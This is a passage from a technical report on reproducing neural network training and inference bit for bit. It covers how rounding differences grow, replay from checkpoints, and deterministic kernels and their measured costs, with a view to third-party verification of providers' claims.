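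A gap can also stop growing late in training, because learning rates usually fall towards the end, which brings the factor by which each step multiplies the gap close to 1 in every direction. Rounding can also remove a gap. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026) describes an experiment that changed the last bit of one input value, which training first used at step 112. At every logged step from 130 until training used the altered value again at step 4,970, the weights were identical to those of the unchanged run.

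The linearised form predicts that the gap grows exponentially when the factor stays above 1. It fails once the gap is large, because the curvature around the two runs then differs. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) derived the prediction of exponential growth and tested it on image classifiers, where the distance between the two runs' weights did not grow exponentially.

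Most language models use Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. These methods keep two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v), and divide the first by the square root of the second to set the size of the update. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, worked out how a small difference passes through AdamW. A gap in the weights changes the gradient by Hₜδₜ, this change enters both averages, and the averages change the next several updates. The gap in m, for example, follows

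δm,ₜ₊₁ = β₁δm,ₜ + (1 − β₁)Hₜδₜ

where β₁ is the share of the old average that each step keeps. Two runs with identical weights can therefore separate if their averages differ. When Liu and colleagues changed m or v by a tiny amount instead of the weights, the runs' updates were about equally far apart after 200 steps. A checkpoint for replay therefore has to contain both averages as well as the weights.

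### From one changed bit to a different model

Summers and Dinneen (2021) showed in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* that a tiny change to one weight can separate two training runs. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, for 500 passes over the data. They then repeated the training, changing only one weight in the first layer, by the smallest amount that FP32 allows. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first pass, 2.33 after the second, and 10.42 after the third. At the end of training, both were close to 90%.

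They repeated this 100 times, changing a different random weight each time. The final accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.21 points, yet pairs of models disagreed on about 10.6% of the test pictures on average. Starting every run from completely new random weights gave almost the same figures (0.23 points and 10.7%), as did keeping the starting weights the same and allowing NVIDIA's cuDNN library to use nondeterministic operations (0.22 points and 10.5%). In this experiment, the size of the original difference hardly affected how different the final models were.

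The instability depends on the kind of model. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, the two runs stayed close throughout training and made identical test predictions. A linear classifier's loss is bowl-shaped and has no ridges. Adding one hidden layer made the runs diverge.

Kwok and colleagues studied when during training a small change matters most. They trained an image classifier up to a chosen step, copied it, changed one copy slightly, and trained both with the same data order and deterministic operations. When neither copy was changed, both finished with identical weights. To compare the final models, they measured the loss along a straight line between the two sets of weights. If the loss rises along this line, the models have settled in different valleys of the loss surface, and the height of the rise is called the barrier.

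Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same small changes had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only changes of about 10% of the network's initial scale produced any barrier.

Summers and Dinneen had found a much slower decline. When they kept training deterministic for the first 50 passes and then allowed randomness, the final accuracies varied almost as much as before. However, Kwok and colleagues made only one change, while Summers and Dinneen introduced new differences at every later step. A replay on another chip also adds new differences at every step, although they are much smaller than those from reshuffled data.

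The weights of two copies of a model can be far apart even when there is no barrier between them. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a larger classifier that had been trained on another set of pictures, and changed one copy's weights near the beginning of fine-tuning by either 0.001% or 1% of their initial scale. The final distance between the two copies was 39.4 after the small change and 40.4 after the large one, with no measurable barrier in either case. This is a problem for a verifier who wants to compare final weights within a tolerance, because a tolerance wide enough for the small change would be almost wide enough for one a thousand times larger.

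Starting from a pre-trained model doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Kwok and colleagues found that, for some language tasks, models with more pre-training were less stable during fine-tuning.

### Language models with the same loss and different answers

Liu and colleagues ran similar tests on language models. They trained a model with 76.8 million parameters for 5,000 steps, changed its weights at various checkpoints by a nominal 10⁻⁵, and continued training the original and changed copies on the same data. The effect depended strongly on the checkpoint. The table compares the copies from two checkpoints after 1,000 further steps.

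| Measure after 1,000 steps | Changed at step 2,000 | Changed at step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the weights, relative to their size | 0.39–0.40 | below 0.015 |
| Positions where the two copies' top tokens differ | about 27% | 1–1.5% |
| Greedy answers that stay identical | 0% | 75% |
| Benchmark answers that stay the same | 87% | 99% |

Despite this, the average loss on new text differed by at most 0.06 nats, while the unchanged model's loss fell from 5.48 to 3.92 nats over the run. On a test of 200 common-sense questions, the change at step 2,000 altered 28 answers, but accuracy stayed at exactly 56%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to near ties. When a model scores two tokens almost equally, swapping their order barely changes the average loss, and on a test, newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. Srivastava and colleagues saw the same pattern between GPU types,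 where their models had similar accuracy but made very different predictions.

A verifier can't check a training run by testing the finished model's accuracy. Summers and Dinneen's models reached about the same accuracy even when training started from different random weights, so a provider could have run a different training job and still passed.

The effect was smaller in OLMo-1B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that Liu and colleagues continued to train from a public checkpoint. The top-ranked token differed between the two copies at 2.27% of positions after 200 steps and 2.30% after 1,000, so the difference had almost stopped growing. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) compared pairs of language models trained on the same data except for one added example. The difference in their losses grew for a time and then slowly shrank. However, an added example is a much larger change than a rounding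 difference. None of these experiments used a model close in size to the leading commercial ones.

### Restarting from committed checkpoints

Because gaps grow over time, the verifier can limit them by replaying the run in short segments. It loads one of the provider's committed checkpoints, repeats the next stretch of training, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The gap at the start of each segment is exactly zero, whatever happened earlier in the run.

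Suppose each step multiplies the existing gap by 1.01 and adds a rounding difference of size r. After k steps the gap is r(1.01ᵏ − 1)/0.01, which is about 170r after 100 steps and 2,100,000r after 1,000. If the verifier divides the 1,000 steps into ten segments of 100, it does the same amount of training, but each comparison only has to allow for a gap of about 170r. It can also check only a random sample of the segments.

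*How Small Can We Go?* gives some direct evidence from a sparse autoencoder, a small network researchers use to study the inside of a language model, trained for 8,000 steps on data from GPT-2. Each copy of the run had a change of size 10⁻⁷ in one batch, at a different step. The table shows how far each copy's weights ended up from the original's, relative to the size of the weights.

| Step of the change | Distance after 2,000 more steps | Distance at the end of training |
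|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.234 | 0.656 |
| 4,000 | 0.045 | 0.083 |
| 6,000 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 7,500 | – | 0.011 |
| 7,950 | – | 0.0001 |

When made with 50 steps left, the change had almost no effect. The middle column compares segments of equal length at different stages of training. Over 2,000 steps, the gap grew almost eight times as large at the start of the run as at the end. Another run received the change in every batch and finished at 0.645, about the same as the run with a single change at step 0. Each figure comes from one run of one small network, so the exact values may not apply to other models.

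Shorter segments need more storage, because the verifier can't restart from a hash and needs a full checkpoint to start each one. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the weights and Adam's two averages take 96 GB in FP32. If the provider saves a checkpoint every 100 steps of a million-step run, it must store 960 TB.

A segment that is short enough at one stage of training may be too long at another. In Liu and colleagues' small model, making the change at step 4,000 left the two copies' updates differing by 4% of their size 200 steps later. Making the same change at step 2,000 left them differing by 96% after the same interval, so the copies were taking almost unrelated steps. With other random seeds, the most sensitive checkpoint ranged from step 1,500 to step 3,500, while the loss fell smoothly throughout. The verifier therefore can't tell from the provider's loss curve where it needs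 shorter segments.

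## Deterministic inference kernels and what they cost

A provider that serves a finished model can avoid many of these differences by running batch-invariant kernels. Thinking Machines released a set of them in 2025. vLLM and SGLang base their deterministic modes on the same idea, and several research groups have tried to get a similar guarantee with less overhead.

### One order of additions for every batch

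Most operations in a language model handle each number separately, so batching doesn't affect them. The long sums are in normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, to keep their typical size steady. The common version, RMSNorm, divides each number by the square root of the average of their squares. A batch-invariant kernel gives each token's whole list to one core, which adds the squares in a fixed order. In a larger batch, each core works through more lists. When a small batch has fewer lists than cores, a faster kernel would split each list among several cores, but the batch-invariant kernel leaves the spare cores idle. Thinking Machines considers this acceptable because a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

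A matrix multiplication kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to a core. The core works through the K dimension in blocks, adding each block's products to a running total for every entry in its tile. The easiest way to make the kernel batch-invariant is to compile one version, with one tile size and one Tensor Core instruction, and use it for every batch.

That rules out split-K and smaller tiles for small batches. Thinking Machines gives the example of a 1,024-by-1,024 output divided into 128-by-128 tiles. Without split-K, the 64 tiles can occupy at most 64 cores, while the H100 chips that Gond and colleagues used have 114. With tiles fixed at 128 rows high, a batch of 129 rows needs as many tiles as a batch of 256.

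Thinking Machines' deterministic kernels ran about 20% slower than cuBLAS. Gond and colleagues measured a much larger gap on a matrix from Llama-3.1-8B, where the same kernels reached at most 194 trillion operations a second, compared with 527 trillion for cuBLAS. They think the kernels are slower because they lack split-K and don't use some newer hardware features that cuBLAS uses. So some of the loss comes from unfinished engineering rather than the fixed order of addition.

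Attention is harder because the server can also divide a single request in different ways. Thinking Machines writes the new tokens' keys and values into the cache before running the attention kernel. Cached and new tokens then share one continuous layout, so the kernel's block boundaries stay the same regardless of how many tokens were already cached.

The kernel still has to split long sums. During decoding, each request adds only one new token per step, so without split-KV a single request with a long context would leave most of the GPU idle. The usual method is to choose a number of pieces and divide the context evenly among them. With 1,000 tokens and four pieces, each piece has 250 tokens.

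Fixing the number of pieces at four doesn't make the sum batch-invariant. Suppose the server processes token 1,000 as part of a prompt chunk that runs to token 1,200. Four equal pieces now have 300 tokens each, so the sum for token 1,000 is split at 300, 600 and 900 instead of 250, 500 and 750.

Thinking Machines therefore fixes the size of the pieces. With a size of 256, the sum for token 1,000 always has three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whatever comes after it. The kernel can then no longer adjust the piece size to keep every core busy at the current load.

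The server must also avoid cutting a prompt in the middle of a piece. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, a post from September 2025, gives an example with two 6,000-token prompts, a limit of 8,192 tokens per chunk, and pieces of 2,048 tokens. SGLang's normal scheduler fills the first chunk with the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. This cuts the second prompt 144 tokens into its second piece, at a point that depends on the length of the first prompt. The deterministic mode takes only 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the last 144 places in the chunk empty. With the attention kernel FlashAttention 3, SGLang gives up split-KV and never splits the sum.

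Zhao and colleagues measured how much time each operation adds to one decode step of Qwen3-235B. Batch-invariant normalisation added 0.20 milliseconds and attention about 14. Matrix multiplications accounted for most of the added time, with each of four groups adding between 8.6 and 19.2 milliseconds.

These kernels give the same logits each time, but a server that samples tokens at random also needs repeatable randomness. SGLang computes a pseudorandom number for each candidate token from a seed supplied with the request. It adds this number to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total, so the same logits and seed always give the same token.

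### Keeping the fast kernels

Gond and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch even if only one user needs determinism. Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then rechecks the tokens under a fixed schedule before releasing them.

Suppose LLM-42 rechecks four positions at a time. It processes the prompt deterministically to get the first token, then generates three more in whatever batches the server is running. It feeds all four tokens back through the model in one pass of fixed size, which gives the same bits each time. This pass produces its own version of the three provisional tokens, plus the token that follows them.

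- If all three provisional tokens match, LLM-42 releases them along with the new fourth token.
- If only the first matches, it releases that one and the recheck's own choice for the second. It throws away the rest and continues from there.

The recheck also overwrites the keys and values that the fast kernels left in the cache. Otherwise, tiny differences in the cache could affect later tokens even though the tokens so far were identical. Each recheck yields at least one token, so generation always advances.

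Rechecking more positions at once takes less time per token, but a mismatch then wastes more work. Rechecking takes up to 0.75 milliseconds per token with small windows and 0.05 with a window of 512 positions. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, LLM-42 had to recompute 6.8% of tokens with windows of 32 and 46.4% with windows of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore recheck short windows from several requests together, for example eight windows of 32.

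Zhao and colleagues avoid rechecking by making batch shapes repeatable. Their system, CoRun, processes each prompt alone. For decode, it always runs a batch with the same number of slots, 256 in their tests, and fills unused slots with dummy tokens. This works because the kernels are position-invariant once CoRun switches off split-KV for decode. CoRun also ties random numbers to the request instead of the slot.

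CoRun works well when most slots hold real requests. With a single active request, it became slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode once the padded batch had more than 64 slots. Short prompts can also wait a long time behind a long one, because only one prompt runs at a time.

*BlockLock* (2026) also uses fixed batch shapes. It added 5.4% to 6.9% to vLLM's latency for groups of four requests to Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled the latency.

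A provider can also keep kernels that are both fast and batch-invariant, and change only how the server chooses among them. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, point out that many fast kernels already add each request's numbers in a fixed order once their settings are fixed. The batch affects the output bits only because the server uses the batch size to choose the kernel and its settings. Detent analyses the code that makes this choice and finds the smallest set of values that the provider has to hold constant. For attention in Llama-3.1-70B, the choice involves 8,076 intermediate values, and fixing three of them is enough.

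Detent then times the permitted settings on sample traffic and keeps a fast combination. The best settings depend on the traffic, and a server using settings tuned for a different type of workload can take up to 4.17 times as long. A provider might therefore want to change settings from time to time, and a verifier would need to know which ones applied to each request.

*EigenAI*, the platform with signed receipts, fixes its GPU architecture and software and uses batch-invariant kernels. Alves and colleagues wrote matrix kernels that assign each output tile to one group of threads, which adds its partial sums in a fixed binary tree without atomic additions. They ran 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines and hashed the prompt, logits and tokens together. All the hashes matched across 10,000 runs.

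### What the deterministic modes guarantee

A batch-invariant server may still give different bits when it divides a prompt differently or reuses cached results. Qin and colleagues therefore define determinism for the whole server. They fix the model's weights, the number formats, and everything about the hardware and software that can affect a value. For each request, they record a sequence of pairs, each containing the logits and the token chosen from them. Two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for random sampling, run at any time and under any load, must satisfy

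sequence₁ ≤ sequence₂ or sequence₂ ≤ sequence₁

where ≤ means "is identical to the beginning of". One run may stop earlier than the other, but wherever both have produced a token, every bit of the logits must match.

This definition does not require the answers to be correct. Qin and colleagues note that a server that always returned zeros would satisfy it. A verifier that replays a request on the same faulty software will reproduce the fault and find no mismatch.

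Qin and colleagues tested vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes against this definition, each with two attention kernels, FlashAttention 3 and one written in Triton, a programming language for GPU kernels. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four combinations matched in every comparison. SGLang with Triton did not, mainly because it uses different methods for prefill and decode. On Gemma3-4B, all four had mismatches in every category. The table shows how many comparisons matched on Gemma3-4B. Vosti is the server that Qin and colleagues built to meet their definition.

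| Mode and attention kernel | Different batches (of 296) | Different prompt chunks (of 90) | Prefill against decode (of 384) | Cached text against fresh (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti, Triton | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

These counts show that a verifier can't rely on the label "deterministic" without testing the particular model and settings. They don't measure how often ordinary users would get different bits, because Qin and colleagues used random tokens as prompts and chose lengths close to the points where servers change their behaviour. Qin and colleagues also say the mismatches aren't necessarily bugs, since a mode can be adequate for its intended use without meeting their definition.

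One cause of such differences is how vLLM's Triton kernel handles fully masked blocks. Attention uses a mask to hide some tokens from others, and the way the server divides a prompt changes which fully masked blocks the kernel visits. Visiting such a block should have no effect, but in this kernel it can change a running maximum from minus infinity to zero, which changes how later numbers round.

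Tests can cover only some of the ways a server might run, so Qin and colleagues wrote a two-part proof for Vosti. One part covers the server program, which schedules requests and manages the cache. This part treats each kernel as an unknown function that depends only on a request's own input, and proves that every key and value in the cache is identical to what Vosti would get by processing the same text from scratch. This is true when the server starts because the cache is empty, and the proof shows that each step keeps it true. A tool called Verus checks the argument.

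The other part shows that the real kernels behave like those functions. Qin and colleagues wrote an analyser that compares two runs of a kernel, one with a token in a batch and one with the same token alone. For matrix multiplication, both running totals start at zero. Both runs take the same number of steps, because K and the block size are the same, and each step adds the same products in the same order, so the totals are equal after every step. For attention, the analyser also proves that visiting a completely masked block leaves the running totals unchanged.

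The proof rests on unproven assumptions, including that the compiler, the GPU, and the translation between the two parts work correctly. It also assumes that the numbers in attention never overflow to infinity, which Vosti doesn't check while it runs. To support these assumptions, Qin and colleagues made 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models, and all of them matched. Vosti currently runs on one GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, so it can't serve many of the largest models.

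### What the published costs measure

The table gathers the main cost figures. "Default" means the same server program with its deterministic mode off.

| Measured by | System | Model and GPU | Baseline | Workload | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Batch-invariant vLLM, early version | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | Default vLLM | 1,000 answers of 90–110 tokens | 55 seconds instead of 26; 42 with a better attention kernel |
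| LMSYS | SGLang deterministic mode | Qwen3-8B, one H200 | Default SGLang | 256 requests with 1,024 to 8,192 tokens in and as many out | 24–46% more time with its two faster attention kernels, 34% on average |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang deterministic mode | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 | Default SGLang | 4,096 requests, all available at the start | 24–36% fewer tokens a second |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang deterministic mode | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 | Default SGLang | 11 requests at once, one needing determinism | About 415 tokens a second instead of 931, reported as a 56% loss |
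| Gond and colleagues | LLM-42 | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 | Default SGLang | The same 11 requests | 911 tokens a second instead of 931 |
| Zhao and colleagues | CoRun | Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3, several GPUs | vLLM batch-invariant mode | 300 requests from each of six workloads | 15–324% more tokens a second |
| Alves and colleagues | EigenAI's matrix kernels | H100 generation | cuBLAS | Matrix multiplication only | 95–98% of the baseline's speed |
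| Qin and colleagues | Vosti | Llama and Gemma models, one H200 | vLLM batch-invariant mode | Decode, four requests at a time | 1.36–3.19 times as many tokens a second |
| Xin and colleagues | Detent | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s | Default vLLM and SGLang | Chats and long documents | 1.04–1.17 times the latency per output token |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang deterministic mode | The same | Default SGLang | The same | 1.59–6.34 times the latency |
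| Xin and colleagues | vLLM batch-invariant mode | The same | Default vLLM | The same | 2.83–10.3 times the latency |

The last column is not a sound basis for ranking the systems. Gond and colleagues' 56%, for instance, is the loss they measured in SGLang's deterministic mode, where one request forces the whole batch onto slower kernels. Their own system lost about 2% in the same test.

Even for a single deterministic mode, the measured slowdown varies widely. SGLang's deterministic mode added about a third to the running time in LMSYS's tests, while Xin and colleagues found that it could take more than six times as long per token. The two groups used different versions of SGLang, different models, and different numbers of GPUs (one versus four). The default mode may also have become faster in the year between the tests, which would increase the relative slowdown even if the deterministic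 mode had not changed.

The units also differ. A server that produces 36% fewer tokens per second needs 56% more time for the same work, so a loss of throughput always looks smaller than the matching increase in time. The EigenAI figure covers only one kind of kernel and excludes attention, scheduling and the server's other work. Two of the rows use another deterministic system as the baseline. In decode, Vosti is faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the default modes of both vLLM and SGLang. It also processes prompts more slowly than either system in deterministic mode.

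Most of these figures come from people comparing their own system with someone else's, and two groups disagree about LLM-42. Gond and colleagues report that it beats SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads even when every request needs determinism. Zhao and colleagues tested it under the same condition and found it slower than both CoRun and the batch-invariant baseline.

The number of rejected tokens may explain part of the disagreement. LLM-42 recomputed at most 11% of tokens in the eight workloads that Gond and colleagues ran on Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 rejected 18% with Qwen3-8B and 45% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They suggest that changes in expert routing caused the higher figure.

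This disagreement matters for verification because LLM-42's low overhead depends on most requests not needing determinism. A verifier who samples records at random chooses them after the provider has answered, so the provider can't know in advance which answers will be replayed and has to make all of them reproducible. LLM-42's 2% loss with one deterministic request in eleven is therefore a poor guide to the loss from making all traffic checkable. In 2025, LMSYS recommended SGLang's deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it was so much slower. Detent's figures are the most encouraging for a provider that has to make all its traffic reproducible, but they cover only two models and nobody else seems to have repeated them yet.

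### Exact comparison on matching machines

If the provider uses one of these systems and it works as intended, a verifier can compare hashes of the logits as well as the text. The verifier doesn't need a record of the server's load, and an honest provider doesn't have to explain mismatches caused by other users' requests.

Replay can also take less compute if prefill gives the same bits as decode, because the verifier can then use prefill. The bits matched in vLLM's batch-invariant mode on Llama-3.1-8B, and in Vosti on every model tested. LLM-42 doesn't give matching bits for prefill and decode, but its recheck already processes many generated tokens in each pass, so a verifier could probably repeat only those passes and skip the fast generation. With CoRun, the verifier has to repeat the decode steps at the same padded size, though it can fill the other slots with more records to check.

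The verifier must match everything that each system holds fixed, including the number of slots for CoRun and the tuned settings for Detent. It also needs the same type of chip. When Alves and colleagues compared an A100 with an H100, the logits differed by only about 10⁻⁷, but none of the hashes matched.

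## Deterministic training and what it costs

A training run is in one way easier to repeat exactly than a chat service, because the developer chooses the examples in each batch, so other customers' requests can't change how a kernel splits its sums. But a training step also includes a backward pass and a weight update, and it usually runs on many GPUs.

### What a training step depends on

To repeat a step bit for bit, the verifier has to match everything in this table.

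| Item | Why it affects the bits |
|---|---|
| Weights and optimiser state | The update starts from the weights and the optimiser's running averages |
| Step number and schedules | The learning rate, batch size and text length can change during the run |
| Training examples and their order | The order decides which batch an example joins and when the GPU adds its gradient |
| Random-number state | Some methods set values to zero at random (dropout), alter images at random, or round at random |
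| Kernels and their settings | They fix the order of additions within each GPU |
| Division of work across GPUs | It decides which numbers each GPU adds before sharing a subtotal |
| Order of sums between GPUs | It decides how the subtotals combine |

The order of examples affects the trained model even within a single batch. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, trained small image classifiers on Google's TPU chips, which are deterministic by design, and changed only the order of the pictures. In one test they put all 50,000 pictures into one batch, so the order made no mathematical difference. The trained models still gave different predictions for some test pictures, because the chips had added the gradients in a different order.

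Sharing a random seed may not be enough either. Srivastava and colleagues generated random integers in PyTorch on five types of GPU with the same seed. The results matched for lists of up to 40,960 entries, but at 40,961 an older GPU produced different numbers. A provider can avoid this problem by storing the random numbers or using a generator that gives the same output on every chip.

Matching most of the conditions between two training runs does little to make the resulting models agree. When Zhuang and colleagues fixed every random seed but left the GPU's kernels nondeterministic, pairs of ResNet-50 image classifiers disagreed on 14.68% of test images, compared with 14.89% when the kernels were deterministic but the seeds differed.

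### What the framework switches cover

PyTorch's general switch for deterministic algorithms covers many operations at once. For example, according to PyTorch, the switch replaces the atomic additions in the backward pass of the fast attention kernel with a deterministic version.

Other settings are narrower. A program can turn off the benchmarking that picks the fastest algorithm for convolutions, the main operation in many image models. It then uses the same algorithm every time, but that algorithm may itself be nondeterministic, according to the PyTorch documentation. A separate setting requires a deterministic algorithm, but it applies only to convolutions. The matrix library cuBLAS has a setting that controls its working memory. Users also have to seed the random-number generators in any other libraries their program uses.

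A training run can contain nondeterministic operations even with deterministic mode switched on. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility*, a guide to its TAO training toolkit, describes a mode that prints a warning when an operation has no deterministic kernel, then runs the operation anyway. One example is the backward pass of a common method for resizing images. NVIDIA chose this behaviour so that existing training jobs would keep working, but a verifier would need to check the log for these warnings. The mode also turns off the two faster attention kernels and uses a plain one instead.

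None of these switches restores the run's position in its data after a restart, or keeps the number of GPUs and the driver version the same. The provider has to record all three separately.

### Waiting in the backward pass of attention

In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that most operations in a language model can be made deterministic during training with little loss of speed. Training batches are so large that a matrix multiplication can keep every core busy without splitting its sums. Attention's backward pass is the exception, as Thinking Machines also points out.

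In attention, each token has a query, which the model compares with the keys of other tokens to decide how much of their values to use. The backward pass computes gradients for the queries, keys and values. The FlashAttention-3 kernel splits the keys and values into tiles and gives each tile to one core, which works through the tiles of queries. Each core can add up the gradients for its own keys and values alone, but the gradient for a tile of queries needs a contribution from every core.

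By default, the cores add these contributions atomically. Qiang and colleagues ran the same backward pass ten times and found that gradient entries differed between runs by at most about 0.0002 to 0.0005. In deterministic mode, the cores add the contributions in a fixed order, and the difference is zero.

Suppose there are four cores and four tiles of queries, and a core takes 4 units of time to compute a contribution and 1 unit to add it. All four cores start with the first tile and finish computing at time 4. They must add their contributions in order, from core 0 to core 3, so core 3 can't start adding until time 7. After that, the cores are staggered and no longer have to wait for each other. If every token can attend to every other token, the fixed order therefore delays the work by only 3 units.

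Language models normally use a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The last tile of keys then affects only the last tile of queries, so core 3 has one contribution to compute while core 0 has four. Core 3 finishes computing at time 4. But core 0 goes first in the fixed order and doesn't reach the last tile of queries until the end of its work, at time 20. Cores 1 and 2 follow, and core 3 adds its contribution between times 22 and 23. The average core has only 12.5 units of work to do in those 23 units of time.

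DASH reduces the waiting by changing the order in which the cores process the tiles. Its simpler schedule starts with the last tile of queries and works backwards. Core 3 then finishes its only contribution at time 8 and can start on the next attention head (a layer has many heads, which do the same calculation independently). With 16 heads, Qiang and colleagues' formulas give about 203 units of time instead of 323.

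The other schedule starts core 0 on tile 0, core 1 on tile 1, and so on. Each core then moves to the next tile and returns to tile 0 after the last, so no two cores ever need to add to the same tile at the same time. For causal masks, the schedule also pairs long jobs with short ones so that every core has the same amount of work. In theory this removes all the waiting.

Communication between cores complicates scheduling on real chips, because a signal from one core to another takes roughly 200 to more than 500 clock cycles. On NVIDIA's H800, with no causal mask and texts of 16,384 tokens, the staggered schedule was slightly slower than FlashAttention-3's own deterministic mode. With a causal mask and large attention heads, it was slower than the simpler schedule because it needed more of each core's fastest memory than the core had.

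FlashAttention-3's deterministic backward pass had up to 37.9% lower throughput than the nondeterministic one. DASH raised the deterministic version's throughput by up to 1.28 times. Even if the largest gain applied to the case with the largest loss, the deterministic version would still have about 20% lower throughput. Attention's backward pass is only part of the work, so DASH sped up a whole block of a language model by 2% to 10%. This range compares two deterministic versions, so it doesn't measure how much determinism slows training.

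Both of DASH's schedules change the order of some additions. A verifier who replays the step with FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode would therefore get different bits, even though each version reproduces its own results exactly.

### The same sum on any number of GPUs

Fixing the order of additions on one set of GPUs doesn't help if the verifier has a different number of GPUs. Zhang and colleagues address this with tree-based invariant kernels (TBIK), which use one addition tree within and across GPUs.

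Suppose a kernel cuts a long sum into eight blocks with partial results p₁ to p₈. TBIK always adds them as

((p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄)) + ((p₅ + p₆) + (p₇ + p₈))

One GPU can compute the whole expression. With two GPUs, each computes one half and they add the two results. With four, each computes one pair. The additions are the same every time, but they happen on different GPUs. This works as long as each GPU's share is a complete branch of the tree, as it is with 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs. It wouldn't work for a machine that drops from eight GPUs to seven.

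Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics problems in 12 set-ups, which combined those four GPU counts with three batch sizes. They used random sampling with fixed seeds. Ordinary kernels gave 12 different answers per problem, and batch-invariant kernels gave 7.87 on average. With TBIK added, all 12 set-ups gave the same answer.

The combination increased the time to generate answers by 22% to 63%. Batch invariance accounted for 10 to 33 percentage points of this and the tree for another 5 to 30. TBIK's matrix kernel reached 63% of cuBLAS's speed in BF16, partly because it has to store partial totals for several levels of the tree. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a demonstration and say they haven't fully optimised it. The tests measured inference times, so they don't show how much training would slow down. They also compared answers and token probabilities, which come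 from the forward pass. To get the same weight update on any number of GPUs, a developer would also have to fix the order of additions in the backward pass and in the sums of gradients.

### From image classifiers to DeepSeek-V4

Older figures make deterministic training look much slower. Zhuang and colleagues measured it on single GPUs with a version of the TensorFlow framework from around 2021. Across ten common image networks, deterministic training took between 1.01 and 2.11 times the GPU time of ordinary training. The paper's abstract reports an overhead of "up to 746%", which comes from a small test network with unusually large 7-by-7 filters on the P100, a chip released in 2016. That figure is the total GPU time as a percentage of ordinary training's, so the extra time was 646%. On the newer V100 and T4 chips, the same network took 2.41 and 1.96 times as long. Most of the extra time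 arose because fewer kernels were available in deterministic mode, and the fastest was not always among them.

*DeepSeek-V4* is better evidence for large language models. The larger of its two models has 1.6 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The company's engineers wrote deterministic, batch-invariant kernels to get matching bits in pre-training, later training and inference. They describe the overhead as minimal but give no figure for it in their account of the kernels.

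Some of the savings come from pairing two attention kernels for token-by-token generation. The first processes each text on a single core, which works well while there are enough texts to fill the GPU. When only a few remain, the second spreads each text over several cores but adds the numbers in exactly the same order as the first. For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own library and stopped using split-K in most cases. Its engineers say the result matches or beats ordinary split-K kernels in most major scenarios.

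The optimiser needs the same care. AdamW updates each weight separately, but DeepSeek-V4 uses a newer optimiser, Muon, for most of its weights. Muon puts each matrix of updates through ten rounds of matrix multiplication, which DeepSeek runs in BF16, so a replay also has to match the order of the long sums in the weight update.

DeepSeek's account shows that a developer can build a deterministic system for a very large model. It is weaker evidence that the overhead is minimal, since that claim comes only from DeepSeek.

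### Why reinforcement learning gives developers a reason to pay

DeepSeek's engineers give debugging as one reason for determinism. When the loss suddenly jumps, they can repeat the same steps and look for the numerical cause. Reinforcement learning is another reason unrelated to outside verification.

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the answers that scored well. A simple form of the weight update is

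change in weights = μ × average of [R(a) × ∇ log π(a)]

where a is an answer, R(a) is its reward, μ is the learning rate, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction that makes the answer more probable. The formula assumes that π, the model's probabilities, is the same when the model writes the answer and when the trainer computes the gradient.

Developers usually generate the answers with a fast inference program such as vLLM and compute the gradients with separate training software. Both load the same weights, but their kernels, number formats and division of work differ, so they assign different probabilities to the same token. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the gap is small on average but can reach 1.0 for a few extreme tokens, which means one program must have assigned the token a probability near 1 and the other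 a probability near 0. *FP8-RL* (2026) warns that the mismatch can destabilize training or make it collapse.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on school mathematics problems. vLLM split each copy of the model across four GPUs, and the trainer divided it differently. When both programs used TBIK, every token probability matched exactly. The trained model solved 73% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 68% with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60% with ordinary kernels. This result is encouraging but covers only one small model on one task. Xin and colleagues list three other systems that produce bitwise identical results in the two programs, including one from Thinking Machines.

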